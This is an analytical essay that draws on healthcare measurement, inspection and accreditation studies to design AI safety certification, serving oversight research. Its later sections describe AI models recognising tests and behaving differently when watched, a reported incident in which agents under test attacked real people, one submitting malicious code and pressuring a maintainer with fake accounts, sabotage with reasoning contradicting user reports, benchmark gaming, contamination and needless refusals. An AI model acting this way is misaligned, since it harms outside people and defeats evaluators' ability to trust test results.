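V28 also penalised some plans that had done little to deserve it. MedPAC compared companies' coding under the two formulas. Those that had coded 20 to 25 per cent above traditional Medicare dropped by 11.5 points on average, and those that had coded below it barely changed, as CMS wanted. But companies that had coded only 0 to 5 per cent above dropped by 7.9 points, more than the 5.5 points for companies that had coded 10 to 15 per cent above. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts to Curb Costs* reports that some MedPAC commissioners called V28 a blunt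 tool that penalises smaller or more compliant insurers. Giving all diabetes the same weight has a similar drawback, because a plan with unusually severe cases gets no more for them than a plan with mild ones.

Members lost less than the industry had warned. In the first two years, insurers passed on 17 to 24 per cent of the expected payment cut through reduced benefits or higher charges, according to KFF. Plans still received a record amount for extra benefits in 2026.

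Medicare has one formula that coding can't inflate. It covers the first three months after a kidney transplant, a major operation that a plan can't find by rereading a chart. A member's risk score in those months uses no diagnosis codes, so MedPAC puts excess coding for these patients at zero. It projects 9 per cent for patients on dialysis, whose scores do use codes.

An AI certifier could apply both ideas to incidents like Anthropic's break-ins. It could count every time a model under test reached a computer outside the permitted range, using network equipment that the certifier controls. It could also weight every incident equally, whether the developer calls it an operational failure or a failure of alignment. Anthropic's lenient label in July would then not have affected its score. As with diabetes, the drawback is that a wrongly connected cable would count as much as a reckless model,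 so the certifier would still need to investigate the causes.

### Leaving out the patients whom doctors avoided

If doctors avoid very sick patients because the state publishes the results, an obvious remedy is to leave those patients out. In 2006, New York began excluding heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock from its published death rates for angioplasty as a trial, and it made the exclusion permanent in 2008.

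Two studies tested whether more of these patients then had the procedure, with conflicting results. McCabe and colleagues compared New York with California, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey, as reported in Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). After adjustment for differences between patients, the chance of an angioplasty rose by 28 per cent in New York and 9 per cent in the other four states. The risk of dying in hospital fell by 24 per cent in New York and 9 per cent in the others.

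Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, matched New York patients with similar ones in Michigan, where the rules had not changed. The share who had an angioplasty rose from 31.1 to 40.7 per cent in New York and from 41.2 to 57.8 per cent in Michigan, so New York fell further behind.

The choice of comparison states doesn't explain the conflict, because Bangalore and colleagues got largely similar results with New Jersey and California, which McCabe's group also used. McCabe's study deserves more weight because it included about 46,000 patients, while Bangalore's had 2,126 matched patients. So the exclusion probably helped somewhat, but the evidence isn't strong. Both studies found that New York's rates stayed below those of the other states.

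A second exclusion seems to have had no effect. In 2010, New York excluded some patients who had suffered a cardiac arrest and were in a coma. Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017), in *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, found that heart attack patients with cardiac arrest were 21 per cent less likely to have an angioplasty in New York than elsewhere before the change, and 18 per cent less likely after it. Chance could easily explain that difference, and deaths did not fall any faster than in other states.

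Narrow definitions may be part of the reason. By 2017, New York's exclusion covered only refractory shock, which does not respond to treatment, according to Healio's *PCI mortality rates unaffected by inclusion of patients with cardiogenic shock* (2017). A cardiologist deciding whether to treat a patient in shock may not yet know whether the case will count. Habits and reputations also persist after a rule changes.

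The exclusion had little effect on the ratings as a whole. When researchers put the missing patients back, the new death rates correlated with the published ones at 0.99 for doctors and 0.92 for hospitals. But when they tried a wider exclusion that covered all shock, 10 to 15 per cent of the doctors rated unusually good or bad under one exclusion rule were unremarkable under the other. A change that barely alters the overall ranking can still affect whether a particular doctor gets a bad rating.

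Exclusions also hide information, so New York's published rates don't show how its hospitals treat the patients most likely to die. And they give doctors a reason to reclassify patients so that they are excluded, as nursing homes could with schizophrenia diagnoses. Another New York policy may have encouraged similar reclassification. From 2011, the state linked Medicaid payment for angioplasties to whether the procedure was appropriate for the patient's condition. The share rated inappropriate fell from 18.2 per cent in 2010 to 10.6 per cent in 2014, but hospitals also began to record more heart attacks and fewer milder conditions. The review *Appropriateness of Percutaneous Coronary Interventions* notes the concern that some doctors had recorded patients as sicker than they were to satisfy the new rule.

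Resnic and Majithia, two cardiologists quoted by Healio, would still collect and review every case but leave the most desperate ones out of the public report. The same approach could keep developers from making their chatbots end every conversation about suicide. A certifier could leave these conversations out of the published rate of harm and have clinicians privately review a sample of them, including some that the chatbot ended.

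For ordinary questions, the certifier can avoid the blind spot by publishing refusals alongside errors, but readers then have to weigh one against the other. Suppose Model A answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 60 wrong, while Model B declines 400 of them and gets 18 of the rest wrong. Doctors find that 300 of the 400 declined questions had a safe, standard answer. Whether 300 needless refusals are worse than 42 extra errors depends on how dangerous the errors are. A hospital and a school might reasonably disagree about that, and neither could see the trade-off in a single combined score.

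### Counting every return to hospital

*Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* (Sheehy, Locke and colleagues, 2023) reports that Medicare's readmission penalty misses nearly one in five returns to hospital among patients with the targeted conditions, because it ignores observation stays. A broader count can reverse the result. The paper cites a study that counted emergency visits and observation stays as well as readmissions, and found that returns to hospital for the penalised conditions had gone up.

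CMS already publishes a broader measure, excess days in acute care, which adds up the time patients spend back in hospital in the month after they leave. An observation stay counts by its length, and an emergency visit counts as half a day. If a heart failure patient comes back for two days, the hospital gains nothing by classifying the stay as observation, because both days still count. It could still gain by sending the patient home a day early, but that is probably harder than relabeling the stay.

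It is unknown whether hospitals would behave differently if the broader count affected their income. Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues noted in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (July 2025) that the penalty still covered only inpatient readmissions.

Sheehy and colleagues explain why a change would meet resistance. Medicare can pay a hospital very different amounts for an observation stay and an admission, so hospitals would object to a rule that treated the two alike only for penalties. Patients could object too, because Medicare covers a nursing home stay only after three nights as an inpatient, and nights under observation don't count. Hospitals also have less influence over returns after the first week, when a patient's illness, neighbourhood and follow-up care matter more. A wider measure holds them responsible for more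 that they can't control.

Widening the measure can be justified even if nobody cheated. Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023), in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, found that between 2009 and 2016, observation stays rose from 2.2 to 4.0 per cent of hospital stays for the penalised conditions, and from 4.2 to 5.8 per cent for other conditions. The similar increases suggest that hospitals were not moving patients to escape the penalty. The measure became less accurate because medicine and billing rules had changed.

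AI products change faster than hospital billing does. Suppose a developer offers a model through its own chat app and also sells access to other software companies. A certifier counts cases in which the model helped a fraudster, but only in the app. The developer adds a filter there, and the count falls from 40 to 15. Fraudsters move to other companies' products built on the same model, where cases rise from 20 to 50. The official count has fallen by more than 60 per cent, but total cases have risen from 60 to 65. This can happen without the developer planning or noticing it.

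Counting harm across all channels would expose the shift, but the certifier would have to get data from companies it doesn't certify. It would also have to decide how much blame the developer bears when a customer has switched off a safeguard. For open models, which people can run on their own machines, a complete count is impossible.

### Retiring a measure that everyone passes

When nearly every provider scores 98 or 99 per cent, most of the remaining difference between them is chance, and collecting the data still takes up staff time. Those are good reasons to retire the measure, but performance may then fall if providers were doing well only because someone was paying them to.

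In 2014, the pay scheme for British family doctors, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, dropped many of its measures. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 of the dropped measures with six that the scheme kept, using electronic records from 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Recorded performance fell immediately on all 12 dropped measures and hardly changed on the six that were kept.

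Some of the fall was probably only in the recording. The largest drop, of 62.3 percentage points, was in lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure, which doctors have to record by hand. Some doctors presumably went on giving the advice without ticking the box, while others may have ticked it for years after a very brief remark, and the records don't distinguish these cases. Laboratory results enter the record automatically. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points, and the share of heart disease patients with a satisfactory cholesterol result fell by 10.7. Most of that decline must be real, at least in the sense that doctors ordered fewer tests. So the care itself got worse, though probably by much less than the largest figure suggests.

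A certifier that retires an AI safety benchmark takes a similar risk. Suppose every leading model refuses 99 per cent of a fixed set of requests for help with making a pathogen. The test no longer separates the models, so the certifier drops it. Developers then have less reason to preserve that behaviour when they train the next model to refuse fewer harmless questions, and some dangerous answers may return. The certifier can easily guard against this by running the old test on each new model as a minimum requirement that earns no credit. The test measures the model's behaviour directly, so the certifier would not face the doubt about recording that Minchin and colleagues did. A capability benchmark is safer to drop, because a developer is unlikely to let its model lose its ability to program.

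### Revised benchmarks and their rankings

AI benchmarks often need repair well before every model passes them. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies of benchmark flaws and found that researchers had repeatedly exposed weaknesses in tests the field considered the best available. It is often hard to trace who made a set of questions, when and how, so it is also hard to find someone to correct it.

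Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, needed correcting within months of its release in 2025 because some of the official answers were wrong, and models lost points for answering those questions correctly. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29 per cent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers did their own review, put the figure at about 18 per cent for the subjects they checked, and started a version that they revise continually.

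In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its results on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repair tasks, and recommended a harder benchmark. It had examined 138 tasks that one of its models could not reliably solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every task except these would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score was then about 81. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory, so a higher score near the top of the table could mean that a model had seen more of the answers in training.

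OpenAI's evidence was good, but OpenAI was not neutral, because its competitor Anthropic held that best score. A certifier would do better to announce in advance the grounds for retiring a test, such as a set share of faulty items, so that no developer can campaign against a benchmark on which it is behind.

Replacing saturated tests can change scores sharply without changing which companies lead. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, removed three popular benchmarks from its overall index and added harder ones. The best score dropped from 73 to 50, although no model had become worse, and the leading models still came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But repairing a benchmark could easily reverse the order of two models one percentage point apart on SWE-bench Verified, because that gap is only five tasks and OpenAI found 82 faulty ones. If a certificate's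 pass mark fell among models that close together, the repair could change which ones passed while leaving the overall ranking almost the same, as with New York's cardiologists.

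## Does it help to hide the test or inspect without warning?

Changing what a regulator counts helps less if people behave differently while someone is counting. Nursing homes raised their staffing around inspections and let it fall afterwards. Regulators have tried to prevent this by hiding the date of a visit, the identity of the observer or the measure itself.

### Patients admitted during an inspection

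The Joint Commission, a private accreditor, inspects American hospitals without warning every 18 to 36 months. Its teams watch how staff wash their hands, handle medicines and keep notes, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, describes a 2017 study in which Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and a colleague compared what happened to Medicare patients admitted during inspection weeks with what happened to those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The study covered 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Hospitals can't choose their inspection week, so the two groups of patients should have been similar, and they were similar on the characteristics the researchers could see.

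Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death per 800 admissions. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.22, so the true effect could be close to zero. But when the researchers reassigned the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the real drop was larger than 99.5 per cent of the changes they found with the random dates. At major teaching hospitals the gap was 0.38 points, which is about 6 per cent fewer deaths.

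Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Infection rates and the other safety measures inspectors care about did not change significantly, and the researchers could only suggest that doctors and nurses were more alert. The staff must have changed more than paperwork, because better records alone would not have lowered mortality. The difference disappeared soon after the inspectors left. Surprise stops a hospital from preparing in advance, but the staff know about the inspection once the team arrives, so even an unannounced inspector sees slightly better care than patients usually get.

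### Washing hands in front of an observer

Hand cleaning shows the effect of an observer more clearly, because researchers can keep recording it after the observer leaves. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, studied a German intensive care unit whose sanitiser dispensers logged every use over Wi-Fi. On ten mornings a student openly watched the staff and found they cleaned their hands on 70 per cent of the occasions when international guidelines call for it. The dispensers logged fewer uses on mornings without the student, and Rahe and colleagues estimated the true rate at about 53 per cent.

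The true rate may have been even lower. They report 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the student there and 2.6 without, a fall of a third rather than the 24 per cent they give. That would put the true rate at about 47 per cent. Use dropped back to its normal level as soon as the student left. A hygiene specialist whom the staff knew well had recorded rates of 80 to 85 per cent in the same unit for years, so who was watching seems to have mattered too.

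*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares open and hidden observers at a hospital in Taiwan. The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour caused by being watched. The hidden observers were mostly medical students, who memorised a short code for what they saw and wrote it down later. Wu and colleagues matched 3,047 pairs of observations by department, occupation, place and time of day. Staff cleaned their hands 78 per cent of the time when the observers were open and 55 per cent when they were hidden. Nurses reacted to the open observers much more than doctors.

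| | Open observer | Hidden observer |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 84% | 54% |
| Doctors | 68% | 57% |

A hospital that used only open observers would have concluded that its nurses were far more careful than its doctors, but the hidden observers rated the doctors slightly higher. Most of the open observers were nurses, so some of the gap may come from how they judged colleagues, although both groups of observers had the same training. If AI models also differ in how much they react to being tested, a test could rank them wrongly even if it raised every model's score.

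Keeping an observer hidden is difficult. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues, 2022), two doctors in uniform observed staff in a São Paulo intensive care unit. If anyone asked, the doctors said they were looking for problems to correct, and as far as they knew, the staff never found out what they were recording. Yet sensors in the rooms measured 70.6 per cent compliance while one of the doctors was present and 40.3 per cent when neither was. The doctors stayed only about 15 minutes a day, while the sensors ran around the clock, so other differences between those hours may explain part of the gap.

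*Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs*, which is based on interviews with hospital staff, describes a more obvious failure. An infection-control specialist recalls that nurses who saw the observers arrive told their colleagues to wash their hands. Other hospitals used students as observers, but staff came to recognise them after about a month.

### Do surprise visits find more problems?

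*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of this question in 23 Danish hospitals. All 23 were told a date for their inspection. Inspectors came on that date at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12. For most of the indicators, they found full compliance 96.4 per cent of the time on announced visits and 95.9 per cent on surprise ones. Over all 113 indicators the difference was 0.6 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. The trial was designed to detect a difference of five points, and its confidence interval excludes differences above about two and a half.

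But the hospitals had little reason to prepare. The accreditor had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation, and many Danish doctors already thought that preparing for inspections took time away from patients. If the hospitals that knew the date didn't prepare, their inspections were in effect surprise inspections too. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what surprise inspections would reveal when a certificate is at stake. Ehlers and colleagues mention an Australian pilot suggesting that more organisations would fail if given only short notice.

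In July 2023, Australia made short-notice assessment compulsory for its hospitals. Assessors typically give about 48 hours' warning, which is too little time to rewrite policies but may be enough to change who is on duty. One tactic hospitals use for scheduled visits is to put their most compliant staff on shift, according to Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment*. They also note that there is little evidence for the new system, and are now studying two Queensland hospitals before and after their first short-notice assessment.

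### Open rules, hidden draw

Bevan and Hood wanted managers to be less certain about what an assessor would measure, but they didn't want assessors to work in secret. They proposed making targets "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". Everyone knows how the assessor chooses what to measure and can see the choice afterwards, but nobody knows it beforehand. They compare this to speed cameras. Drivers can look up where the cameras are, but they don't know which ones are switched on or exactly what speed will trigger them.

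They use the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients, to explain why the timing matters. A statistical check of deaths among family doctors' patients, run on old data, would have identified him in 1988. If he had known about the check and its threshold while practising, he would probably have kept the number of murders below that threshold. The same check would also have put many innocent doctors under suspicion.

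Bevan and Hood would add random visits at which inspectors talk to staff face to face. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where an employee gave inspectors a useful tip on almost every visit. An AI certifier could likewise learn things from a developer's engineers that it would not learn from any benchmark.

A certifier could also copy the speed cameras by publishing a long list of tests and drawing a few by lot once the developer has submitted its model. Suppose a developer must spend $1 million per test to make a model do well without making it safer, or $6 million to make it safer in a way that passes every test. If the certifier always uses the same three tests, gaming costs $3 million and is the cheaper choice. If it draws three from a list of 20, a developer must spend $20 million to be sure of passing by gaming. If the developer games only ten,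 all three drawn tests will be among them about one time in ten. Like the audit of the clinic's records, the draw makes faking more expensive than real work, and no test has to be kept secret.

The figures are invented. The draw works only if the tests differ enough that a developer can't game them all in the same way. Manheim makes this point about diversification, one of four tools he discusses for protecting a measure, all of which have drawbacks.

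| Tool | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Hide what the measure contains | People work it out from past results, or an official leaks it |
| Randomisation | Draw the measures or their weights by lot | Results depend partly on luck, which seems unfair |
| Diversification | Use many different measures | It fails if one trick works on all of them |
| Criteria set afterwards | Choose some measures or weights once the results are in | Officials could favour someone, and feedback comes late |

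Some of these drawbacks shrink when a regulator combines the tools. For example, officials who choose the weights after seeing the results can help a friend, but not if they committed beforehand to a lottery. Manheim thinks secrecy works best for a measure that is used once and then replaced, like an exam paper. Even then, students who know the usual type of question have an advantage.

Health systems have hardly tested these tools. The English star ratings combined many targets, which is a kind of diversification, but managers gamed the few that mattered most. Inspectors have long made surprise visits, but the evidence on their effects is thin, as described above. No health system appears to have run a trial in which it chose its quality measures at random or set their weights afterwards. A regulator that used these tools for AI would be relying mainly on theory.

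### When a model recognises a test

An AI test may not stay hidden, because the developer may know the questions in advance or the model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Unlike a nurse, who can see the observer, a model has only the task's text and tools to go on, but test tasks often look artificial. AISI calls evaluation awareness an important limitation of its own work, because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour and make the results unreliable.

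Evaluators usually look for evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning, where it may remark that the situation looks like a test. Both the presence and the absence of such a remark are weak evidence, because a model may recognise a test without writing so, or write so and then behave as it would have anyway. The model's statements to the user are even weaker evidence. In one set of tests, AISI gave models a history in which they had already begun to sabotage some work. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its account to the user disagreed in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two earlier Claude models.

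More realistic tests should help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used scenarios that the models could not reliably tell from real use, though the researchers still list evaluation awareness as a limitation. Some dangers are easier to test realistically than others. An evaluator can imitate an ordinary day of programming quite well, but can't set up a real attack on a power station.

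Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a real company because it thinks nobody can be hurt. Evaluators had told the models in Anthropic's break-ins that they were in a simulation. A model that suspects the test is about its own conduct may instead hold back. An evaluator who finds that a model thought it was being tested therefore also needs to know what the model thought the test was for.

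### The replays of the July incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to find out what a criminal could do with them. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents under test had been acting against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In August AISI could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, and described its analysis as "a mixed picture", quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

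On 23 October AISI published an analysis of why the model had done it. The institute had replayed the scenario with different information. When it told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked as often as before, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. So the model doesn't seem to have attacked because it mistakenly believed everything was simulated. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

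AISI would not rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognised the test, though Anthropic doubted it. In Anthropic's own replays, the attack rate fell from 83 per cent with Mythos 5 to 13 per cent with the newer models. If the newer models were just as inclined to attack and differed only in holding back when they recognised a test, they would have had to recognise it and hold back in at least 84 per cent of the runs in which they would otherwise have attacked.

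The improvement is large enough that some of it is probably real, and not just the result of models recognising the test. Recognition could still explain all of it, though, because nobody can count the times a model recognised a test and didn't mention it. Even a real improvement in this scenario wouldn't show how the newer models behave in others.

The hand-washing studies settled a similar question by recording what staff did when no observer was there. The AI equivalent is a record of what a model does in ordinary use. For common behaviour, such as cheating on programming tasks, that record would contain plenty of cases. Attacks on software projects may be too rare for the comparison to work. Replays of an incident will also become less useful with time, because models trained after it became public may have read about it.

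### When the developer has seen the questions

An account of an incident in a model's training data is an example of contamination, which often happens by accident. Developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, and people post benchmark questions online, discuss them and copy them into other collections.

An evaluator can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of a well-known set of 1,000 questions right, but only 80 per cent of 1,000 new ones. The new questions might be harder, so the evaluator also tries both sets on an older model, whose training ended before the first set was published. If that model scores 70 per cent on each, the two sets are about equally hard, and the ten-point gap probably comes from contamination. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points. With 100 questions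 in each set, the standard error would be 5 points and the result much less convincing.

Ten points can hide a great deal of memorising. If the model can answer 80 per cent of such questions unaided and has memorised a share m of the old ones, its score on the old set is

m + 0.8(1 − m)

This equals 0.9 when m is 0.5. The model could have memorised half of the test and gained only ten points, because it would have got most of those questions right anyway. The better models become, the less a contaminated score stands out. That is a serious problem for a safety certificate, because the certifier most needs to know about the questions a model would have got wrong unaided.

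Test questions are no longer new once developers have seen them, so many evaluators keep theirs private. However, the most capable commercial models run on their developers' computers, and an evaluator who tests one there has to send the questions to the company being tested. Contracts and promises not to keep records forbid the developer from using the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check that it complies. The developer could remove this risk by giving the evaluator the model itself, but it would then risk losing its most valuable property. A developer that can submit version after version and see each score also learns which changes help, so a certifier with a private test has to limit the number of attempts.

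### A test that neither side can see in full

On 27 August 2026 Google announced a pilot of what it called double-blind evaluation, which is meant to remove this choice between exposing the questions and exposing the model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe the method in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with data without seeing it, adds details in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

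The test took place in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. It worked roughly like this:

1. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the evaluator supplied its prompts and the code to run them.
2. OpenMined's software, PySyft, passed the requests between the two sides, and each approved what would run.
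3. Cryptographic checks gave both sides evidence that the enclave would keep the model and the prompts private.
4. The model answered the prompts inside the enclave, on Google's cloud service.
5. The evaluator could see the prompts and the responses but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Google had the weights but could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on auditing AI companies, used the system first, with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used it with its own prompts. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK institute had tried an earlier version with GPT-2, an old and freely available model, and part of a public set of biology questions. Neither the model nor the questions were secret, so the 2026 pilot was the first to protect confidential material.

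The pilot showed that the method can work with a commercial model. But it used one of Google's small, cheap models, well behind its current generation, and didn't show that the method would be practical for the largest models or for agents that need the internet and hours of computing time. Google also owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators had to trust the enclave's hardware and the cryptographic checks more than they would have if a neutral party had run the cloud service.

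Even a perfectly working enclave would leave three doubts. First, the evaluator has to know that the model inside is the one customers will get, and Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 showed that this can't be assumed. Second, the unpublished questions may be so close to published ones that the model has in effect seen them. Third, the method does nothing about evaluation awareness, because the model still reads every question. Patients in a double-blind drug trial don't know whether they are getting the drug, whereas Google's version only hides each organisation's secrets from the other.

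An enclave also doesn't make a poor test better. If a set of chemistry questions poorly predicts whether a model would help someone make a weapon, hiding the questions only keeps the developer from training on them.

### What the public loses when a test is private

Keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Because the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were public, outsiders were able to show that many of its official answers were wrong. If a secret test had as many errors, a developer might lose its certificate because its model gave correct answers, and be unable to prove it. Rival developers and the public would also have to trust the certifier's result, even if they suspected that the pass mark was too low.

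Bevan and Hood's rule suggests a compromise in which the certifier publishes the questions after the test. Suppose a certifier has 2,000 private questions, draws 500 at random for each round and then publishes them with the answers and the models' responses. If outside experts find that 60 of them are faulty, the certifier can correct the results. Because the draw was random, it can also estimate that about 12 per cent of the remaining questions are faulty, give or take 3 percentage points, without showing them to anyone. The certifier would need 500 new questions every round, and would have to reuse a few hidden questions from one round to the next to check that the test isn't getting easier or harder.

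This would suit tests of honesty, or of whether an agent cheats at its work. It would not suit detailed questions about growing a pathogen, which would be dangerous to publish even after the certifier had finished with them. The certifier could instead show those questions to a few independent specialists and publish their estimate of the error rate. The questions would then get much less scrutiny than a public benchmark does, even though mistakes in them could do the most harm.

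## How well do accreditors perform when those they certify pay them?

The public has to rely more on a certifier's honesty and competence when the certifier keeps more private. Most American hospitals pay the body that certifies them, so they offer a long record of how certifiers perform under this arrangement.

To treat Medicare patients, a hospital must meet federal conditions on matters such as infection control and fire safety. It can ask state inspectors to check, or pay one of four private accreditors that CMS has approved for hospitals. The accreditor inspects it at least every three years. If the hospital passes, CMS "deems" it to have met the conditions, and the state does not routinely inspect it. In the 2021 fiscal year, 82 per cent of Medicare's 4,272 hospitals qualified this way, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The Joint Commission accredited more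 than four-fifths of that 82 per cent.

Accreditors are also quicker than states to inspect. CMS tells states to give new facilities a low priority if an accreditor could inspect them instead, and states typically return only every three to five years, depending on their budgets. But an accreditor depends on fees from the hospitals it inspects, and a hospital that dislikes the result can switch to a competitor.

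### What the second inspection found

Until March 2020, CMS checked accreditors by sending a state team to a sample of facilities within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The team did a full inspection of its own without knowing what the accreditor had found. If it found a serious deficiency, meaning that the facility failed an entire Medicare condition, and the accreditor had reported nothing comparable, CMS counted a miss. These are the results for the 2019 fiscal year:

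| | Re-inspected | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Official miss rate | Misses as a share of facilities with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

The official rate divides the misses by all re-inspections, so the accreditors of home health agencies look five times as good as those of hospitals. But they were no better at finding serious problems, as the last column shows. State teams found far fewer problems at home health agencies, mainly because Medicare sets no conditions for these agencies' buildings, and buildings account for many of the deficiencies at hospitals. A regulator that re-tests AI models should report the share of flawed models that a verifier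 had passed. If it divides by all models instead, a verifier whose clients have few flawed models will look competent even if it misses those flaws.

In the 2020 fiscal year, state teams got to 40 hospitals before the pandemic stopped them, and accreditors had missed serious problems at 18.

These figures exaggerate the accreditors' failings, because even two competent teams will disagree. Suppose a hospital has three serious problems, and a good team has a 60 per cent chance of noticing each one. If two equally good teams visit independently, the second will find at least one problem 94 per cent of the time, and will find one that the first missed 56 per cent of the time. CMS's method would record a miss at about six in ten of the hospitals where the second team found a problem, even though the first team was just as careful. To separate leniency from ordinary disagreement, CMS would need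 to know how often two state teams disagree about the same hospital. Some problems may also have arisen between the two visits, and the method doesn't count problems that only the accreditor found.

CMS also graded the accreditors on measures such as whether they told facilities their results on time and reported the right number of inspections. Average scores from 2017 to 2019 were mostly above 90 per cent, yet the accreditors missed serious problems at 47 per cent of re-inspected hospitals in 2018 and 42 per cent in 2019. CMS retired the measures because everyone did well on them, and later acknowledged that they were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors inspected.

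### Inspectors who sell advice

Some accreditors sell consulting, including mock inspections, to the facilities they inspect. CMS began investigating after a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* article and asked for public comments the next year. It received 128, about evenly divided, according to CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026). Accreditors and the facilities that bought their advice mostly saw no conflict of interest, and argued that nobody understands the standards better than the people who apply them. Critics replied that an accreditor could overlook a client's problems to make its advice seem effective, or exaggerate them to sell more advice. Many of the defenders told CMS that its policy on separating the two businesses was adequate, although CMS had no such policy.

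CMS also found two cases in which an accreditor's inspector worked for a facility the accreditor was inspecting. Some accreditors let facilities choose periods when they would not be inspected, and some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them.

CMS published the new rule in June 2026, and it takes effect in June 2027. It limits when an accreditor may sell consulting, including mock inspections, to facilities it accredits. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* reports that an accreditor may not sell consulting in response to a complaint. Inspectors may not help inspect a facility in which they or their immediate family have an interest, a restriction that CMS (2026) describes as keeping accreditors independent. An accreditor that performs badly will have to publish a plan to correct its failings.

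The rule removes one of the inspector's conflicts of interest but doesn't end the coaching, because hospitals may still buy a practice inspection from another consultant at any time. It also doesn't change the main arrangement, in which the hospital chooses and pays its accreditor.

The rule also changes how CMS checks accreditors. Missouri Hospital Association's *CMS Finalizes Changes To Requirements for Accrediting Organizations* (2026) explains that CMS is phasing out the second inspection. State teams will instead accompany the accreditor's inspectors and grade their work. The AHA, which represents American hospitals, had asked for this change. Its advantage is that both teams see the same hospital at the same time. But the inspectors will know they are being graded, just as the nurses in the hand-washing studies knew they were being watched. CMS will therefore learn how well accreditors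 can inspect, but much less about how well they inspect their paying customers when unobserved.

### Did patients at accredited hospitals do better?

Missed deficiencies matter most if they harm patients. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) used records of 4.2 million Medicare admissions to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. The comparison adjusted for patients' recorded illnesses and for each hospital's size, location and teaching status.

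| | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant. The difference in medical deaths met the usual threshold for significance, but not the stricter one that Lam and colleagues set because they were making four main comparisons. They concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did about as well as those accredited by its competitors.

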